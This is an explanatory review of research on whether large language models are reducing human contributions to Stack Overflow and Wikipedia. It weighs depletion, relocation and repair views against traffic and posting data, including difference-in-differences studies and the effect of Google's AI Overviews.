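# Will large language models erode human contributions to Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and other open knowledge?

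## The worry and the main views of it

Wikipedia, an encyclopedia, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, are open knowledge commons, which volunteers build in public and anyone may read and reuse. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of writing, including both sites. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people have been able to ask an LLM what they would once have typed into a search engine or posted on a forum. Some researchers fear that these people will stop visiting the commons and then stop adding to it, so that the knowledge the models learned from becomes outdated. Others think the sites were already declining for other reasons, or that the damage is real but avoidable.

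### How the two sites work

Jeff Atwood, who co-founded Stack Overflow, describes it as "a sort of Wikipedia website for computer programmers". Programmers who are stuck post a question, usually with the code that fails, and others post answers, which readers vote up or down. Votes earn the writer reputation points, a public score that also unlocks powers such as editing other people's posts. Strangers with the same problem can find the page for years afterwards. On the site's fifth birthday, Stack Overflow (2013) counted over 5 million questions answered across its network and hundreds of millions of people helped, or at least forty people per question.

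Most people who answer questions started by asking them. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes the usual path, in which a newcomer asks a simple question, returns a week later with a harder one, and months later answers someone else's simple question.

Anyone can change nearly any Wikipedia article, and other editors check the change against the cited sources and argue about it on a discussion page. Unlike contributors to Stack Overflow, Wikipedia editors don't earn points or answer questions from individual users. They get a very large audience and the respect of other editors, though hardly any reader learns their names. In *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, a white paper commissioned by the Swiss Wikimedia association, Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) describe how readers become editors: editors write articles, Google lists them, searchers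 click through, and a few of those searchers start to edit. Visitors also see the banners asking for the donations that keep the site running.

Some statistical evidence supports this cycle. *Collaborative Development in Wikipedia* (2012) reports that articles with more views gained more contributors, and that more contributors brought more views. But older articles kept gaining readers who were less likely to contribute, perhaps because they found nothing left to add. Wikipedia probably loses fewer future editors from a missed visit to a finished article than from a missed visit to an incomplete one.

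Economists call what these volunteers make a public good, because one person's reading takes nothing away from another's and nobody has to pay for access. Public goods tend to be undersupplied because people can use them without contributing. Stack Overflow got around this by making the public good a by-product of getting help. Programmers ask in public because they want their programs to run, and the thread stays up afterwards. A private chat with a chatbot leaves no public thread. The answer may be just as good and arrive sooner, but it stays in one person's account, where search engines don't list it and strangers can't correct it. The company that runs the chatbot may learn something from the log, but the next person with the same problem has to start again.

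### The warning, and an older one behind it

The best-known statement of the worry is *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (Burton, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). Its 28 co-authors look beyond Wikipedia and Stack Overflow to ask how LLMs might help or hurt collective intelligence, the capacity of a group to achieve what no member could alone. According to the Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, they expect LLMs to let more people join discussions by helping with translation and writing, to speed up the generation of ideas, and to produce summaries that help divided groups find common ground. But they say LLMs could also undermine people's motivation to contribute to commons like Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, and that heavy reliance on proprietary models could make knowledge less open and less varied. They also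 warn of false consensus, where a model leaves out minority opinions and its users conclude that everybody agrees.

Burton and colleagues warn about what could happen but do not measure whether it has. They recommend that developers disclose the sources of their training data and submit to outside audits and monitoring. Those steps would show whose work a model had learned from, but would not by themselves bring readers back.

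The warning also concerns motivation. A commons can lose a contribution because the asker no longer needs to ask or because the answerer no longer sees the point of answering. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* describes University of Auckland work on the answerers, which found that skilled people drift away as AI makes their expertise harder to distinguish from a generated reply. A remedy aimed at askers might not help retain these answerers.

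The idea is older than chatbots. Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, opened a workshop in Oxford with the talk *The Sum of All Human Knowledge in the Age of Machines* (2015). Google had been showing facts from Wikipedia directly in its results since 2012, and MIT Technology Review noted that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was reading them out too. Taraborelli called the resulting problem the paradox of reuse. As *Good Question!* (2026) restates it, the more useful a site's content becomes elsewhere, the less reason people have to visit the site and help write it. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) extends the point to LLMs, which can repeat what they learned in training without naming the source.

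An early test partly supported the paradox. *TWikiL* (2022) summarises a 2018 study by Vincent, Johnson and Hecht of Reddit and Stack Overflow posts that linked to Wikipedia. The posts drew a lot of attention, and the study estimated that Wikipedia was worth $1.7 million in advertising revenue to the two platforms, but Wikipedia gained neither edits nor page views. However, a separate study by Moyer and colleagues found that links on one large Reddit forum clearly raised views of the linked articles. The 2018 result is also weaker than the paradox, which implies that Wikipedia loses readers rather than just failing to gain them.

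### Depletion

On the depletion view, people use an LLM instead of visiting, asking or answering on a public site. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, documented a drop in activity on Stack Overflow that coincided with ChatGPT's release, and compared it with similar sites that ChatGPT should not have affected. They argue that this substitution harms future models as well as the public, because it reduces the supply of human-written training data those models need. Monthly questions on Stack Overflow fell from 207,169 in March 2014 to 969 in September 2026, by the count in Cornelißen (2026), *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*.

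Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar gave the view a formal model in a 2026 economics working paper. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce it to a line of algebra:

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe

G is the stock of shared knowledge now and G′ is the stock in the next period. A fraction δ goes out of date each period. People's average effort, e, adds to the stock at the rate λ, because someone who works through a problem usually leaves a little knowledge behind for others. The stock is steady when losses equal additions, at G = λe/δ. If a tenth of the stock goes out of date each year and effort adds 0.08 a year, the stock settles at 0.8. If effort halves, it settles at 0.4. The decline would be gradual, so users would notice little wrong for some years.

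AI affects the model through effort, e. Accurate AI recommendations make a person's own effort less worthwhile, so people put in less and produce less public knowledge as a by-product. The AI's recommendations then get worse too, because they draw on the same knowledge. If people cut their effort sharply enough, the model has two steady states, one rich in knowledge and one poor, and a society can tip from the rich one to the poor one. Kallel and El Louadi stress that this is conditional. The collapse need not happen where curiosity, professional duty or a licence to practise keeps people working at problems, and nobody has yet measured how far effort falls.

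Depletion also has a slower form that a count of questions would miss. A site that keeps fewer of its newcomers can look healthy until its regulars leave. SmarterArticles reports a study of seven Stack Exchange communities, sister sites of Stack Overflow, by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University. On the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half after ChatGPT's release, with little change among committed regulars.

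### Sorting and relocation

The rival account is that users had begun to leave Stack Overflow before ChatGPT launched in 2022, and that chatbots completed the decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, and volume had fallen by nearly half from its peak by the time ChatGPT launched. Strict moderation put newcomers off. From about 2020, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, developers were joining programming groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking questions was more relaxed.

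The second part of the account is that chatbots answer the routine questions and leave the hard ones to people. Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community made this case in a post on 29 October 2026, which Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes at length, arguing that predictions of the site's death "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". In the company's 2026 survey of developers, 64% of respondents said they visit less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking more advanced ones and using the site to verify AI answers. The old answers also still reach people through AI assistants and coding tools that were trained on them or look them up.

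The company is partly right but overstates its case. The archive survives, and many people use it without seeing the site. But access to old answers doesn't provide new ones, and at under a thousand questions a month, there must be few advanced questions, even if they are all that remain. The company also sells products to AI developers and businesses, and its post promotes those as much as the public site. Developers interviewed in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* mostly regard Stack Overflow as an archive.

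The stronger half of the case is relocation, the idea that questions and answers have moved to private chats and other less visible places rather than stopped. Kallel and El Louadi do not claim that this has happened, but they grant that it fits the fall on Stack Overflow as well as depletion does, because a count from one site cannot distinguish unasked questions from those asked elsewhere. They add that AI may raise λ, the public yield of a given effort, by helping developers turn quick fixes into documentation that others can use. They also note that Socrates feared writing would ruin memory and that most such alarms have proved false, though they acknowledge that earlier tools stored or spread reasoning rather than doing it for people.

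Where questions move matters a good deal. The next person can still find a question that moves to an open Reddit forum, but if it moves to a company's internal wiki or a private chat, only people with access can use it, and for everyone else the result is hard to distinguish from depletion.

### Repair

People who hold the third view accept most of the depletion diagnosis but don't think the decline is inevitable. Tarkowski and Valdelli argue that for years Wikipedia gave search engines content and got visitors in return. Nobody had negotiated this informal exchange, so nobody could enforce it when it began to fail. They call the result a "dark commons", a hidden layer that feeds AI products without getting credit or anything else in return, and they warn that any commons that doesn't act will end up like Stack Overflow.

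They reject two common responses. They argue that closing the commons to machines would defeat its purpose, and that the problem arose from leaving it open in the hope that wide reuse would somehow benefit it. Instead, they want visible attribution, openness about how AI companies use the material, and contributions in return. These contributions would include money, for instance through licensing deals, but AI companies could also tell Wikipedia's editors what users ask about and where its coverage is thin. They also want the Wikimedia movement to be helping build and govern its own AI interfaces by 2030, so that readers still use the commons directly.

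Contributors may also want agreements with the platforms that host their work. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (2025), a study of the 2023 strike by Stack Exchange moderators and contributors, traces the dispute to tensions with the company that predate generative AI. It recommends binding commitments to community input and a workable alternative for those who want to leave.

The weak point of the repair view is contributors' bargaining power. Open licences already permit reuse of their work. Contributors could in principle withhold their work together, but *Good Question!* concludes that in practice those who reuse it have had the leverage.

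### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about what caused the decline. ChatGPT arrived everywhere at about the same time, when the trend was already downward, so a decline after its release doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT was the cause. To estimate its effect, researchers mostly use two methods. Difference-in-differences takes the change on a site that ChatGPT could affect and subtracts the change over the same months on a similar site that it could hardly affect. An interrupted time series extends a site's own earlier trend past ChatGPT's release and measures how far the real figures depart from it.

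People also disagree about what kind of knowledge is being lost. If chatbots take over only beginners' questions that have already been answered many times, the archive loses little, though the site may lose the beginners. If they also take over new and difficult problems, the public record stops growing where it is most needed. *Coding Alone?*, a study of the code-sharing site GitHub, supports a position between these two. It finds that developers' output is becoming less closely tied to their participation in public knowledge sharing, but that the exchanges that depend most on context and on meeting new people have declined less than those an AI can readily replace.

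The worry that fewer readers will mean fewer contributors applies mainly to Wikipedia, where human traffic fell by 8% in the year to January 2026. The cycle in which readers become editors is plausible, and the Wikimedia Foundation treats a break in it as a central risk. Tarkowski and Valdelli rest much of their case on this cycle, but they concede that nobody has precisely measured its value, and they class a fall in editing caused by AI as one of the more hypothetical effects.

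The last dispute is over whether anything can replace or prevent the loss. The simple model above assumes that AI adds nothing to shared knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this its most vulnerable assumption, and cite AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures any biologist can use. Stack Overflow has opened a trial exchange where AI agents post and verify solutions for one another. Depletion may correct itself if machines can add enough new knowledge. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the terms that the repair camp wants to negotiate. Kallel and El Louadi also propose a way to test the depletion model. Its most distinctive prediction is that AI's answers will eventually get worse in the fields where people rely on it most. If they don't get worse over a long enough period, that prediction has failed.

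## Stack Overflow: what caused the fall and what is being lost

Stack Overflow received 109,120 questions in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, just over half its March 2014 peak of 207,169. By Cornelißen's count, the monthly figure had dropped to 4,166 by December 2025, and it fell to 969 in September 2026. Stack Overflow (2017) reported over 8,000 questions on a typical day, compared with about 32 a day in September 2026.

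### How far to trust the counts

The counts come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the site's database. Published figures for the same month often differ because the usual query leaves out deleted questions, and people keep deleting old posts for years, so a month's count tends to shrink. Simov Labs' *Data Intelligence Report* (2026), which used an older copy of the data, gives 209,224 questions for March 2014, about 2,000 more than the latest count. Older months have had more time to lose questions, so the true fall is probably a little steeper than the counts show. In *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI*, jpluimers (2026) published a query that includes deleted questions, and its results still show the collapse.

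Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* put the number of questions for December 2025 at 3,862. In August, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gave 3,314 for that December, and in October Cornelißen gave 4,166. Deletion could explain the drop from 3,862 to 3,314, but not the later rise to 4,166. Moderators may have restored some posts, or the company may have changed how it stores them.

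The company also began testing a redesigned site in February 2026. The query counts only posts stored as ordinary questions, so it would miss any questions the redesign moved into another format. But 97% of the fall since November 2022 had happened by December 2025, so the redesign can explain very little of it.

### ChatGPT's first six months

In the most careful test of whether ChatGPT caused the fall, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two of these, Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, take university-level and research-level maths questions. The free version of ChatGPT at the time scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school maths exams, so it was a poor substitute for either site. The other two, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, are for programmers. OpenAI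 did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, so people there needed a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to reach it.

The researchers counted posts, meaning questions and answers together, on each site in each week from January 2022 to May 2023. They then fitted a difference-in-differences regression:

log(Posts<sub>p,t</sub>) = α<sub>p</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub> + β × Treated<sub>p,t</sub> + ε<sub>p,t</sub>

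In this equation, p is the site and t is the week. The term α accounts for each site's usual size, and λ for anything that affects all five sites in the same week, such as Christmas. Treated equals one for Stack Overflow from the week of ChatGPT's release and zero otherwise, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. β therefore measures how much more Stack Overflow changed after the release than the comparison sites did.

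The estimate of β was −0.163. Because the regression uses the logarithm of posts, this is a decrease of 1 − e<sup>−0.163</sup>, or about 15%, relative to the number of posts expected from the comparison sites. The standard error of 0.058 gives a plausible range for the decrease of roughly 5% to 24%.

That 15% is an average over six months in which people were still adopting ChatGPT. When the researchers estimated a separate effect for each week, the gap began to widen steadily about eight weeks after the release and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. Questions alone fell by 10% on average, but that estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

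The method assumes that the five sites would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. The result held when the researchers gave each site its own trend, extended the data back to 2019, or dropped the Russian and Chinese sites. But the study had one affected site and four comparison sites, so its estimate of ChatGPT's effect would include any other shock that hit only Stack Overflow in early 2023.

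Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call 25% a lower bound. Some mathematicians and some Russian and Chinese programmers did use ChatGPT. If they posted less as a result, subtracting the change on their sites makes the estimate too low. The same problem stopped the researchers from extending the analysis past May 2023. People in Russia and China soon had models at least as good as the original ChatGPT, and newer models were much better at maths, so the comparison sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI.

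The paper's own figures contradict its claim that the fall in the first six months, from about 60,000 posts a week to 40,000, equalled more than five years of the earlier decline. They show that weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year, so a drop of 20,000 is just under three years' worth.

The researchers found that posts by first-time users fell by only 8% relative to the comparison sites. The fall was about 22% both for users with 1 to 10 earlier posts and for those with 11 to 100, and 15% for those with more than 100. Experienced users cut back on answers more than on questions, perhaps because a smaller audience makes answering less rewarding.

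Votes barely changed. The share of questions with negative scores stayed flat, when it should have dropped if ChatGPT had taken only the bad questions. The decline in posts varied more by programming language. It was especially steep for Python and JavaScript, and activity generally fell more for languages used in more GitHub projects (a correlation of −0.45). ChatGPT had been trained on more code in those languages and presumably answered questions about them better. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general computations on graphics chips, rose slightly, though not significantly, as interest in AI grew.

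Stack Overflow's 2023 survey of individual programmers gives weaker support. Among its 89,184 respondents, those who used ChatGPT were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute weekly than similar respondents who did not. This probably understates the difference, because programmers who had already left the site were unlikely to see the survey.

### Two more estimates

*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) uses a different comparison. An early version of the work, *Generative AI and UGC* (Burtch, 2023), compares the period from October 2022 to March 2023 with the same months a year earlier, which removes seasonal swings. Burtch and colleagues found about 15% fewer daily questions across the site's 50 most popular topics, and estimated that by the end of March 2023 the site had lost about a million visits a day, around 15% of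 its traffic. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues quote the result for questions as a fall of roughly 20% in posting within 15 weeks.

They then ran the same test on Reddit forums about the same programming topics and found no decline. They say this is because people go to Reddit partly for company, whereas Stack Overflow offers little beyond the answer. The finding counts against the idea that programmers had simply lost interest in asking each other questions. Some of Stack Overflow's questions may still have moved to Reddit, since new arrivals there could have made up for people who left Reddit for ChatGPT.

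*Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, a paper in *Information Systems Research*, gives the third estimate, an average fall of 14.09% in questions, with the fall reaching 27.88% by May 2023. Three teams using different methods got similar figures, so ChatGPT very likely reduced posting in those months, with the reduction reaching about a quarter by the end.

The studies disagree about newcomers. Burtch and colleagues found the decline concentrated among newer users, and the *Information Systems Research* paper also reports stronger effects on inexperienced users, with fewer people joining and fewer staying. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found little change among first-time posters. Different definitions may explain part of the conflict. Burtch and colleagues measured the age of the asker's account, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted earlier posts, so someone who opened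 an account years before posting would be an old user in one study and a new one in the other. Two of the three studies suggest that newcomers are leaving, which is the worse outcome for the site because most answerers start out as askers.

### The moderation explanation

Many programmers blame the site's moderators. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score. Jpluimers adds that people had already asked the fundamental questions on most topics, that few new languages had become popular, and that much discussion had moved to GitHub. By jpluimers' rough reading, the number of answers per question also fell, from more than one until about 2018 to fewer than one from 2020.

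These causes are real, but they fit the years before ChatGPT much better than the years after. The decline is usually dated from 2014, which is a little early. March 2014 was the busiest single month, but PPC Land's yearly totals stayed above two million from 2013 through 2017 and peaked at 2,183,926 in 2016. The total then fell by an average of about 8% a year, to 1,336,266 in 2022. It fell by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, to 108,981.

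If questions on Stack Overflow had kept falling by 8% a year after 2022, there would have been about a million in 2025. They fell faster after the pandemic high of 2020, by around 15% a year, and at that rate there would have been about 820,000. The actual number was about an eighth of that lower projection. This is a rough extrapolation, not a controlled estimate like those for the first six months. Something else could have changed after 2022, but to explain the gap it would have to be very large and have begun around the end of that year.

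Moderation is a poor explanation for the fall, because moderators had been closing questions for years. Their strike ran from June to August 2023, too late to cause a fall that researchers measured up to May. The strike was also partly about AI. Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity gain, community strain*, treat the strike and vandalism of the site's content as signs of a community splitting over the company's AI initiatives. The company itself attributed a 14% drop in traffic in April 2023 to developers trying GPT-4, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are reports of StackOverflow's fall greatly exaggerated?* (2023).

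Moderation probably made the later fall worse. The Pragmatic Engineer points out that ChatGPT is polite and answers every question. Once it existed, a programmer whose last three questions had been closed had little reason to stay on Stack Overflow. The Reddit result fits this explanation. A friendlier Stack Overflow might have kept more of its users, but ChatGPT would still have taken many of the routine questions because it is faster and more patient.

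### Which questions disappeared

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of Python question disappeared. The researchers used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions, 30 chosen at random from each day, into basic, intermediate and advanced. Basic questions fell from an average of 33% of the total before ChatGPT's release to about 7% three years after it, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The code in the questions also became more complex, by a standard measure of how many separate paths a program can take.

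The mix of questions changed most on topics where AI had the most training data. Han and colleagues compared the most common fifth of the site's topic labels with the rarest fifth. Basic and intermediate questions declined fastest under the common labels, while their decline under the rare labels was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of advanced questions rose in both groups. Some rare topics grew quickly as a share of the site. For example, questions about connecting software to OpenAI's models rose from 0.008% of the total to 0.150%. The researchers found no similar shift in topics when they ran the analysis on data from 2019 to 2022, which makes a long-running trend an unlikely explanation.

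Other researchers find the same pattern. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a working paper in which Neha Sharma of the Wharton School found that many routine questions seem to have moved to AI tools, while more novel problems still need people. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), Dominik Gutt and Martin Quinn found that the switch to ChatGPT depends on how complex a question is and how the asker used forums before. The flat vote scores in the del Rio-Chanona study are weak evidence against this pattern, because votes are a poor measure of difficulty. A simple question that thousands of people share can score very well. That study also stopped after six months, when the change in difficulty had barely begun.

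The number of advanced questions fell steeply, even though Han and colleagues found that their share rose from 15% to 54%. If those shares apply to the whole site, advanced questions fell by roughly 86%, from about 16,400 a month in November 2022 (15% of 109,120) to about 2,250 in December 2025 (54% of 4,166), while basic questions fell by about 99%.

| | November 2022 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
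| All questions | 109,120 | 4,166 | −96% |
| Basic (33%, then 7%) | about 36,000 | about 290 | −99% |
| Advanced (15%, then 54%) | about 16,400 | about 2,250 | −86% |

The arithmetic is rough because it assumes that questions about Python are typical of the site. But the conclusion would hold even if all 969 questions in September 2026 were advanced, since that would still be 94% fewer advanced questions than in November 2022. Had the earlier decline of 8% to 15% a year continued for three years, it would have removed between a fifth and two-fifths of them.

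So the site has lost most of its hard questions as well as its easy ones. The claim that chatbots leave the hard problems to people is true only in that hard questions now make up a larger share of those asked. The missing questions were not mainly duplicates, either. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates made up 3% of posts. That may be low, since it can include only the duplicates that somebody recognised, but it is far too small to explain a fall of this size.

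### Who stopped answering

A question without an answer adds little to the commons, so the loss also depends on who still answers. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, followed people who had used Stack Overflow in the year before ChatGPT's release through the year after it. Among those with at least ten posts, they separated people who mostly asked from people who mostly answered, using 80% of a person's posts as the cut-off for each. Only about 5% of users had posted enough to be classified.

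In an interrupted time series analysis, people who mostly answered questions gave fewer answers after ChatGPT's release, while people who mostly asked them posted fewer questions and, on average, more answers. Those extra answers looked more like ChatGPT's replies to the same questions, which suggests that some of their writers were using it despite the site's ban. The share of answers accepted by the question's author fell by about two percentage points at the release for people who mostly asked, and rose by about the same amount for people who mostly answered.

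Kim and colleagues interpret this as AI helping askers become answerers, but their own breakdown suggests that the average rose largely because people who answered only occasionally had left. Among the people who mostly asked, 4,506 answered at least one question before the release and none afterwards, while only 611 did the reverse. The 2,802 who answered in both years gave almost exactly as many answers as before. The number of askers who also answered fell by more than half, from 7,308 to 3,413. Some of that drop is ordinary turnover, because Kim and colleagues chose people who were active in the first year, and such a group nearly always shrinks in the second.

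The established answerers were also the most likely to ask about new subjects. After the release, 3.3% of their questions had a topic tag that had not existed before it, compared with 1.9% of questions from people who mostly asked. If the established answerers leave, the site loses their questions about new technology as well as their answers to other people's questions.

There is some evidence that experts are leaving. Infrastructure News' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* reports that Kenny Ching followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months for a University of Auckland working paper, *When Effort Stops Signalling*. Less established users tended to leave first, but high-reputation users left faster after generative AI became widely available, and the gap between the groups steadily closed. Ching blames the faster exits on signal compression, which means that expert answers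 become harder to tell apart from AI-written ones.

The evidence that experts left is stronger than the evidence for why they left. Experts would also leave if there were fewer questions worth answering, and the number of questions was falling quickly over the same period. A study could separate the two explanations by comparing topics where questions fell by the same amount but chatbots differ in how well they answer. If experts leave faster where the chatbots are good, that would favour Ching's explanation. If they leave at the same rate, the shortage of questions is probably enough to explain their departure, and restoring experts' recognition would do little to bring them back.

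## Wikipedia: fewer readers, and whether fewer editors follow

When a programmer asks ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow, the site immediately loses a question. The effect on Wikipedia is less direct, because almost all of its visitors only read. The Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 puts Wikipedia's monthly audience at about 1.5 billion people and its editors at about 273,000, or one editor for every 5,500 readers. Wikipedia could therefore lose many readers to AI without any effect on editing for years, or at all. The evidence on whether AI reduces visits is much stronger than the evidence on whether fewer visits reduce editing.

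### How many readers Wikipedia has lost

In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views on Wikipedia were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) repeats this figure. An earlier count, in the Foundation's *Investigate rise in May 2025 unique devices and reader metrics* (2025), had put May page views by apparently human visitors 9% above the year before. Page views in Brazil had risen by 440%, from 275 million to 1.5 billion. Much of this traffic came from bots disguised as people, and the Foundation reached the 8% figure after improving its bot detection and recounting.

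The Foundation blamed chatbots and search engines that use Wikipedia's articles to answer questions without sending people to the site, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. It also blamed social video, where many younger people now look for information. The 8% decline may be slightly overstated. Some disguised bots were probably visiting in 2024 too, and they inflate that year's count unless the Foundation recounted it just as strictly.

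The longer record of human page views on Wikimedia's sites shows no fall when ChatGPT came out. Henner (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, puts yearly views at 94% of their 2016 level in 2022, 98% in 2023, 97% in 2024 and 91% in 2025, though the last figure covers only part of the year. The drop came as Google was extending AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its ordinary search links, to more than 100 countries. That timing fits search summaries better than chatbots as the cause, but chatbots were also gaining users.

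Other counts give a different size and timing for the fall. Movement Insights, a team at the Foundation, reports that page views grew from 16.8 billion a month in 2022 to 19.4 billion in 2024, then fell to 18.0 billion in 2025. Its 2024 figure is about a quarter higher than Henner's, probably because it includes more automated traffic. Henner also quotes estimates from Similarweb, a web traffic company, that daily visits fell by 22% between March 2022 and March 2025.

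The Foundation expects the fall to continue. Its plan says that nearly 90% of Wikipedia's visitors have historically come through Google and that this flow is now in "structural decline".

The losses vary widely by subject. Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, compared readership in 2016–2019 with the year to March 2026 for a sample of 5,000 articles from a list of those editors consider especially important. Across eight languages, views fell by 26%. Mathematics, physical sciences and technology lost between 43% and 85%, while biography and geography lost less than 10% in half of the languages. The ranking of subjects was nearly the same in every language.

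Chatbots are good at explaining maths and science, so substitution would produce this pattern. But Villa's comparison starts well before ChatGPT, and Villa thinks social media, apps and changes in Google's rankings also contributed. English Wikipedia lost only 15%, the least of the eight, although LLMs work best in English and English speakers use them heavily. If AI were the main cause, English should have been among the worst affected.

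### The effect of Google's AI Overviews

Google's staggered launch of AI Overviews allows a better test. Google made them a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but not in the European Union until early 2025. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used this gap to compare English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French versions live in Europe.

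They measured search referrals (visits through search engine links) from December 2023 to December 2024. The data covered 499,927 articles that exist in both English and German, and 530,873 in both English and French. The table gives the average number of search referrals per article per month.

| | Before (December–April) | After (May–December) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, compared with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
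| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, compared with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

English articles kept 84.30% of their search referrals and German articles kept 89.16%. The ratio of the two is 0.9455, so English referrals were 5.45% lower than if they had followed the German ones. The same calculation for French gives 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan got these results from a difference-in-differences regression. With margins of error, the estimates range from roughly 3% to 8% for the German comparison and 2% to 7% for the French.

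About two-thirds of the fall in English referrals was not caused by AI Overviews, because it also happened where Google had not launched them. Some of it is probably seasonal, since the later period includes the summer holidays.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that AI Overviews reduce visits to English Wikipedia from search by about 100 million a month. English Wikipedia has averaged roughly 7.5 billion page views a month over the past decade, according to figures from Seets and colleagues, so the direct loss is a little over 1%. The full loss is larger because people who arrive from a search often click through to other articles. Such clicks make up about 40% of Wikipedia's traffic.

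The 5% figure is also an average that includes searches where Google showed no AI Overview. When one did appear, the chance of a visit to Wikipedia must have fallen by considerably more. If the whole effect came from the United States, which accounts for 40% of traffic, search referrals from there fell by about 12% to 14%. That estimate is slightly too high, because Google launched AI Overviews in some other countries before the end of 2024. But even in the United States, Google showed them for only some searches, and the data include other search engines, so the estimate still averages in searches without an AI Overview.

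The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The researchers found no significant change when they tested a false launch date of March 2024. However, English articles had been gaining readers relative to French ones before May, and if that trend would have continued without AI Overviews, the true effect is about 10% or 11% rather than 4.82%. Comparing English with Japanese articles gives 16.5%, but that comparison ends in July because AI Overviews reached Japan in August.

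Seasonal patterns may explain part of these differences. None of the checks covers the same months in an earlier year, so they can't show whether English referrals normally fall further than German ones after April. The German result also loses statistical significance if, without the launch, the two languages would have drifted apart each month by more than 40% of the largest monthly change before it.

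Google argues that AI Overviews help publishers because they make searching easier, so people search more, and because their links send people to more relevant pages. A count of visits can't show whether the remaining visits are more useful, but it does include any extra visits from increased searching and from links in AI Overviews. These did not make up for the visits Wikipedia lost.

Google's argument may hold for some other sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang, Cui and Zhang that found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews. They suggest Reddit gained because it rarely ranked near the top of ordinary results, but AI Overviews link to it often. Wikipedia already ranked near the top, so it had less to gain.

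### Whether editing has fallen with readership

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research, including a 2011 study of Chinese Wikipedia by Zhang and Zhu, which suggests that a larger audience gives editors more reason to contribute. They did not measure edits themselves, but their method would work for that too. If fewer readers mean fewer editors, newcomers' edits to English articles should have fallen after May 2024 relative to edits to the German and French versions.

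Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) looked at edits in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*. They collected the 1,000 most-viewed English articles of each month and kept the 2,206 that editors had created since January 2020. They gave each article's title to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, and asked for an encyclopedia article. They converted the Wikipedia article and the GPT-3.5 version into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and scored how closely the two matched. They classed articles that scored above the median as similar to ChatGPT's output, and the rest as dissimilar.

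If people were using ChatGPT as a substitute, the similar articles should have lost more activity. After ChatGPT's release, similar articles up to six months old received about 29,000 fewer views and about seven fewer edits a month, relative to dissimilar ones. The drop in views is clearly different from zero, with a plausible range of about 15,500 to 42,500. The range for edits runs from 14 fewer to slightly more, so ChatGPT may have had no effect on them. Among articles older than ten months, there was no significant effect on edits.

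Even the result for views is hard to interpret. Activity on the similar articles barely changed after ChatGPT's release, and the gap opened because activity on the dissimilar ones rose. ChatGPT may have prevented the same rise in the similar articles, but the dissimilar ones may simply have covered subjects that became more popular in 2023. Some articles may also have scored as similar only because their titles made the content easy to guess. Nearly all the articles in the six-month comparison date from after September 2021, when GPT-3.5's training data ended, so ChatGPT would have had little information about recent events.

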